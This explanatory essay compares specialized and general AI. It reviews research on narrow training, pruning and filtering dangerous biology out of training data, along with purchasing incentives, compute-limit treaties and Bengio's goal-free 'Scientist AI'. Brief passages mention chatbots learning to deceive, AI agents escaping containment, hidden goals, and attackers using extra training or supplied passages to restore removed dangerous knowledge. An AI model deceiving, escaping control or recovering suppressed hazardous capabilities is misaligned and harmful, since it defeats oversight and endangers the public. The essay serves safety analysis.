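Even if specialized AI is safer than general AI and nearly as useful, it is a realistic option only if developers can build it and keep it from gaining other skills, and if companies and governments choose it. AlphaFold shows that this is possible for some tasks, but it is harder for work that general-purpose models now do best, such as programming.

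### Training on one subject

The most direct way to make a specialized system is to train a network only on data from its subject, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold. Developers can also start from a general-purpose model and either train a smaller model to imitate its answers on one subject, which is called distillation, or remove the skills they don't want. Or they can delete unwanted subjects from the training data, so that the model never learns them.

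In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied when an AI can be trained on one subject alone. They suspected that some hard skills depend on easier ones that the subject's own data doesn't teach. For example, a student who read only advanced physics papers would probably learn little physics, because the papers assume the reader already knows algebra.

One test of this idea used an artificial puzzle. Each example contained 64 digits, all ones or zeros, and four switches, each with its own group of four digits. If one switch was on, the network had to say whether that switch's group contained an odd or even number of ones. If all four were on, it had to answer for the 16 digits in all four groups together. The four-switch task is very hard to learn directly, but much easier for a network that can already handle each group, because it only has to combine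 four answers.

Of 40 networks that trained on the easy and hard versions together, 27 learned the hard one. None of the 40 that trained only on the hard version learned it, even after two billion examples. The hard version made up only a fifth of the successful networks' examples, so they did not succeed by practicing it more.

So broad training is sometimes necessary, but the experiment doesn't show how often. Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. Even the broad training in the experiment covered only the hard task and its four parts. A chemistry model might similarly need some arithmetic and physics but nothing about hacking. But nobody has a full list of what a skill such as planning a clinical trial depends on. Developers of general models avoid this problem by including almost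 everything in the training data.

### Cutting down a general model

Michaud and colleagues also compared ways of turning a general network into a smaller, specialized one. Besides distillation, they tried pruning, or deleting parts of a network and then training the rest to restore its performance. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to specialize it in predicting Python code. To reach the same accuracy, the pruned model needed less training data than models of the same size that they distilled or trained from scratch. They describe this finding as tentative, but a simpler test with handwritten digits gave a similar result.

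Pruning makes a model smaller, but it may not remove the model's other skills. In some of the puzzle networks, the researchers deleted as many neurons as they could while preserving one hard task, yet a little extra training often restored the ability to do a different task. They solved this problem by training the networks, before pruning, in a way that penalized the use of many neurons. In the Python experiment, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, so the model probably has no separate set of Python neurons.

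The study did not test what else the pruned language model could still do. This is an important gap because the argument that specialized agents are easier to control depends on their lacking other skills.

### Filtering the training data

Someone who can modify a model can often restore a skill that its developers removed. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that a few hundred steps of extra training, or fewer, can undo existing methods of removing skills. They therefore tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous material at all.

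The researchers used a general-purpose model to list terms from papers on risky areas of biology. A program then searched the training data for documents that contained at least two of these terms. In the strictest version, the researchers deleted all of these documents, about 8% of the main training data. In another version, a small AI model checked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

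The team trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, and tested them with multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so the researchers also used harder versions that made guessing less useful. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics than an unfiltered model did, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

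It was also hard to teach the filtered models the missing material. They still did poorly after 10,000 steps of extra training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Methods that suppress knowledge in a finished model failed more than ten times sooner. One of these methods, circuit breaking, even stopped working after extra training on ordinary encyclopedia articles.

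However, when O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer to a question, the model could use it. An agent that can search the web might therefore find much of what its developers left out of its training data. Combining filtering with circuit breaking helped, but no model withstood an attacker who used both extra training and such passages.

This weakness could be useful to a company that runs a model on its own computers. The company could leave dangerous biology out of the model and give only trusted scientists access to a database containing it. Filtering would then be less of a hindrance to vaccine researchers, who need some of the same knowledge as an attacker.

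Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, so a mostly harmless article could lose a few medical phrases and keep the rest. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models, the largest of which had 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities.

The most effective version of the filter weakened the largest model so much on medical text that an unfiltered model could match it with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. If whole documents were deleted instead, the unfiltered model needed about one thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did as well as unfiltered models on subjects unrelated to medicine. Their biology scores fell slightly,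 so a filter can damage subjects close to the one it removes.

Rathi and Radford also found that the filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions. But the models were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, such as neurology from infectious disease. It would therefore be difficult to make them refuse questions about only one branch.

Both studies show that developers can keep a subject out of a model, at least at this size. But a model that knows about everything except virology is still general. To make an agent as easy to control as Carlsmith's specialized researcher, developers would have to remove skills such as hacking and persuasion. Persuasion is part of so much ordinary writing that a filter could hardly remove it without removing most of the text. Hacking looks easier to filter out, but deleting texts about it might not be enough, because Claude Mythos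 became good at hacking by getting better at programming in general.

### Whether specialized AI depends on general AI

These methods often rely on general AI, which is a problem for its critics. Michaud and colleagues say that most systems for a particular subject are now general models with extra training. The small security model that Nie and colleagues built is one example. Even the filters needed general models to pick out the dangerous terms or label the examples. If the best specialized systems come from general ones, giving up general AI would mean losing them too.

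The dependence objection is much stronger for specialized systems that work with language or computer code than for those that learn from biological or physical data. Training AlphaFold, GraphCast and AlphaGenome-style predictors, for example, does not require a chatbot.

Even specialized systems built from general-purpose models depend on models that already exist, not on AGI. A laboratory that needs a general model to build them could also keep that model secure and release only the specialized systems. Vaccine makers similarly grow a dangerous virus in a secure building and give patients a killed version.

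But a fair comparison has to count the danger of the general model among the risks of specialized AI. If the general model is powerful enough to escape, the laboratory has to contain it, and containment can fail, as it did with OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026.

The objection becomes stronger over time if every improvement in specialized systems requires a more capable general model to learn from, because stopping at today's general models would then eventually stop progress in the specialized ones too. Whether this is so depends on how a general model's abilities are organized, a question Michaud and colleagues raise. If the model is mainly a large collection of separate skills, developers should be able to move the few they need into a small model. If its abilities come from one underlying way of thinking, a specialized system of equal strength might have to contain most of the general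 one. Their pruning results don't settle the question, because a network can store separate skills in the same neurons.

### Why buyers prefer general models

Even if developers can build specialized systems, customers may not want them. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) explain why general-purpose models appeal to police forces. A specialized tool needs labelled data, an established method and expert engineers. Once a force has access to a general model, it only has to write a prompt to use the model for another task. The same model can draft an email, summarize a witness statement and sort reports by urgency.

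Suppose, with invented numbers, a specialized tool costs £400,000 to build, and a general model costs £2 million a year and can do 50 different jobs. A force that needs only one job done should buy the specialized tool, but building specialized tools for all 50 would cost £20 million, and several of the jobs might be too unusual for anyone to have the data needed to build one.

Governments are also pushing toward general AI. A British government review estimates that fully digitizing public services, largely with AI, could save more than £45 billion a year. Officials and police officers also start using chatbots without waiting for a formal decision. An understaffed police force has little reason to wait years for a specialized tool.

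Relins and Birks think this convenience reduces safety. To build a specialized tool, developers have to define the task, inspect the data and measure the errors, and in doing so they also learn how safe the tool is. A police force can skip all of this work if it uses a general model. Relins and Birks recommend that forces use specialized tools where viable, and that they pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there is enough evidence about how it behaves in police work.

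But they admit that often no specialized tool will be viable, because the data doesn't exist, the task is too new or the cost is too high. They want forces to record this finding, so that a force chooses a general model because it needs one and not just because it is convenient. This is close to a necessity test for individual purchases, and it is more practical than a single judgment about all AI, since a force could use a specialized system to compare faces and still conclude that it needs a general one to summarize documents.

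The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and it doesn't measure how often specialized tools would be viable. Policing is also an unusually hard case for specialized AI because so much of the work is reading and writing. The authors acknowledge that specialized tools have a poor record in parts of criminal justice too, but they claim that people can find and measure these tools' faults more easily.

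Relins and Birks count a product as general if any step in it uses a general-purpose model, even if the product does only one job. Under this definition, which is stricter than El-Mhamdi and colleagues', many of the "domain-specific" language models on sale today do not count as specialized alternatives.

The paper also raises a problem for tool AI, which relies on people to check what a system does. If a general model writes a long analysis, an officer can be sure it is right only by repeating much of the work. An officer who reads and approves it without doing so may miss a mistake because the writing is fluent. Scientists often have a better check, because they can test a drug in the laboratory and the result doesn't depend on how convincing the AI's report was. But they have no quick experiment for deciding whether a summary of 500 papers left out the most important one.

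### What a rival's choice shows

Companies and countries keep choosing general AI over specialized AI, which is evidence that general AI benefits those who choose it, but not that specialized AI would fail to produce cures. A factory may use a cheap process that pollutes a river even if a cleaner process makes the same product. Similarly, a company that builds general AI collects the revenue, while most of the people exposed to the risk are neither its owners nor its customers.

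Countries might also build superintelligence even if they would all prefer that nobody had it, because each fears being the only one without it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, call this a collective action problem. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without stopping others, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

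How much one company or country can reduce the danger by switching to specialized AI depends on what its rivals do. If OpenAI switched entirely to specialized systems while its competitors kept developing general ones, the world would still face most of the danger. That is a good reason to want an agreement, and it may even be a reason for a cautious company to keep developing general AI. But it doesn't show that humanity as a whole lacks an alternative, because the competitors could stop too.

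Governments can also change what companies find profitable. Aguirre would make developers of AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence strictly liable, so they would have to pay for any harm it caused even if they had been careful. More limited systems would be protected from this rule, which would give companies a financial reason to prefer specialized AI wherever it was good enough. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, so liability alone would still leave general AI cheaper for developers than its risks justify.

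### Where rules draw the line

A law that favours specialized AI has to distinguish it from general AI. In one of the main proposals, Aguirre combines his ratings of autonomy, generality and intelligence with limits on the computing power used to train and run a system. He would enforce these limits partly through security features in the chips.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies more on the amount of computing used in training. It would ban new training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models. The limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's 10^27, and even DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese language model, exceeded it, taking about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

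Since these limits could also apply to specialized systems, the agreement would exempt safe AI with a particular application, such as self-driving cars. It would also restrict research on better training methods, but only as far as necessary to prevent more capable general models.

AlphaFold 2 would pass easily under both proposals. Even if its 128 processor cores had run at full speed (roughly 6 × 10^13 operations per second each) for all eleven days, they would have performed about 7 × 10^21 operations, which is below the level at which MIRI's agreement would require approval. In Aguirre's scheme, AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence, so its developers would face no requirements before training.

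Training the largest version of the protein model ESM3 took about 1.07 × 10^24 operations, according to its developer, EvolutionaryScale. This is just over MIRI's limit, so the model would need an exception, and regulators might not consider it safe enough for one. Under Aguirre's ratings, its developers would still face no requirements before training, because the model is strong only in intelligence. That is the wrong result if the main danger is misuse, because the ratings don't depend on whether a model could help somebody design a virus.

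A general model with extra training in chemistry is an even harder case. In Aguirre's scheme, it would be strong in both generality and intelligence, so its developers would have to register it. They would also need advance approval if someone could easily turn it into an agent. Under MIRI's limits, the result depends on which training regulators count. The extra training alone might be small enough to need no approval, but the total would probably exceed 10^24 if regulators included the original model's training. A developer might also claim an exception by calling the product a chemistry application.

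| System | Aguirre's tiers | Scher and colleagues' limits |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | No requirements before training | No approval needed |
| ESM3, largest version | No requirements before training | Banned unless it gets an exception |
| General model tuned for chemistry | Registration, or approval if it can easily become an agent | Depends on whether the original training counts |

Inspectors can measure computing much more easily than generality, but computing is a poor guide to whether a system is specialized, and becomes a worse one every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a general model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, less than AlphaFold 2 is estimated to have taken. A limit low enough to stop the general model would then also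 stop AlphaFold 2. This is one reason Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research.

Enforcement would burden some developers of specialized AI as well. The agreement would require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep their chips in a monitored facility. A drug company could probably accept this, but a small laboratory might find it expensive. The larger obstacle is that governments are not yet willing to adopt the agreement, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They propose introducing it in stages.

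### A general system without goals

Specialized AI is one possible alternative to the general agents that companies are building. Bengio and colleagues propose another, a "Scientist AI" that would know about many subjects but have no goals of its own. It would explain the world and answer questions, and people would decide what to do with the answers.

One part of the system would form theories to explain the available data, and the other would use these theories to work out how likely an answer is. Suppose a scientist asks whether a drug will damage the liver. One theory of how the drug works has a 60% chance of being right and implies a 10% risk of damage. The other has a 40% chance and implies a 60% risk. The system would answer that the overall risk is 30% (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 60%).

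The same method could help scientists choose experiments. An experiment helps decide between two theories only if they predict different results. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can therefore design good experiments without being an agent whose goal is to make discoveries.

Developers train chatbots to imitate human writing and to give answers that people like, and a chatbot can learn to deceive in the process. A Scientist AI would instead learn to explain why people write what they do. If a company claimed that its drug was safe, for example, the system would consider both that the claim might be true and that the company might want to sell more of the drug.

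A system that only makes predictions, such as the Scientist AI, can still influence events. For example, an election forecast may change how people vote. To prevent this, developers could have the system predict what would happen in an imagined world where it did not exist. They could also use it to check other AI systems. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the action if that chance was too high.

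Aguirre would allow "oracles" that understand many fields but lack goals and the freedom to act on them. If such systems worked, they could defeat the claim that general agents are necessary, even if specialized AI fell short. Suppose defenders of general AI proved that curing Alzheimer's disease required a system that understood chemistry, genetics and medicine together. They would still have to show that the system needed goals and the freedom to act on them.

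A Scientist AI would do little to prevent deliberate misuse, because someone could ask it how to make a virus more contagious. Its operator could make it refuse, but someone who stole the model might remove that protection. People could also build it into an agent. A simple program could repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to achieve some goal and carry out the answer. The programmer would choose the goal, but the combined system might be as hard to stop as any other agent.

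A Scientist AI might also be less useful than an agent. If Gwern is right that systems learn better when they can act, it would fall behind wherever its human users were slow to run the experiments it suggested. This might matter little in much of biology, where laboratory work takes most of the time anyway.

The Scientist AI proposal is a research plan, and its safety claims rest on arguments, not tests of a finished system. Bengio and colleagues expect a Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, which should bring it closer to the single best solution to its training problem. They say today's models tend to become more deceptive as developers train them with more computing power. But any real system would only approximate the best solution, and someone would have to show that the remaining errors were harmless and that no hidden goals had developed. The system would also have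 to perform well enough on real scientific problems for researchers to choose it over an agent.

Nobody has shown that a Scientist AI works, so a company can fairly say that it can't use one now. That objection is weaker when the company is asking for years and hundreds of billions of dollars to build AGI, which nobody has shown to work safely either.
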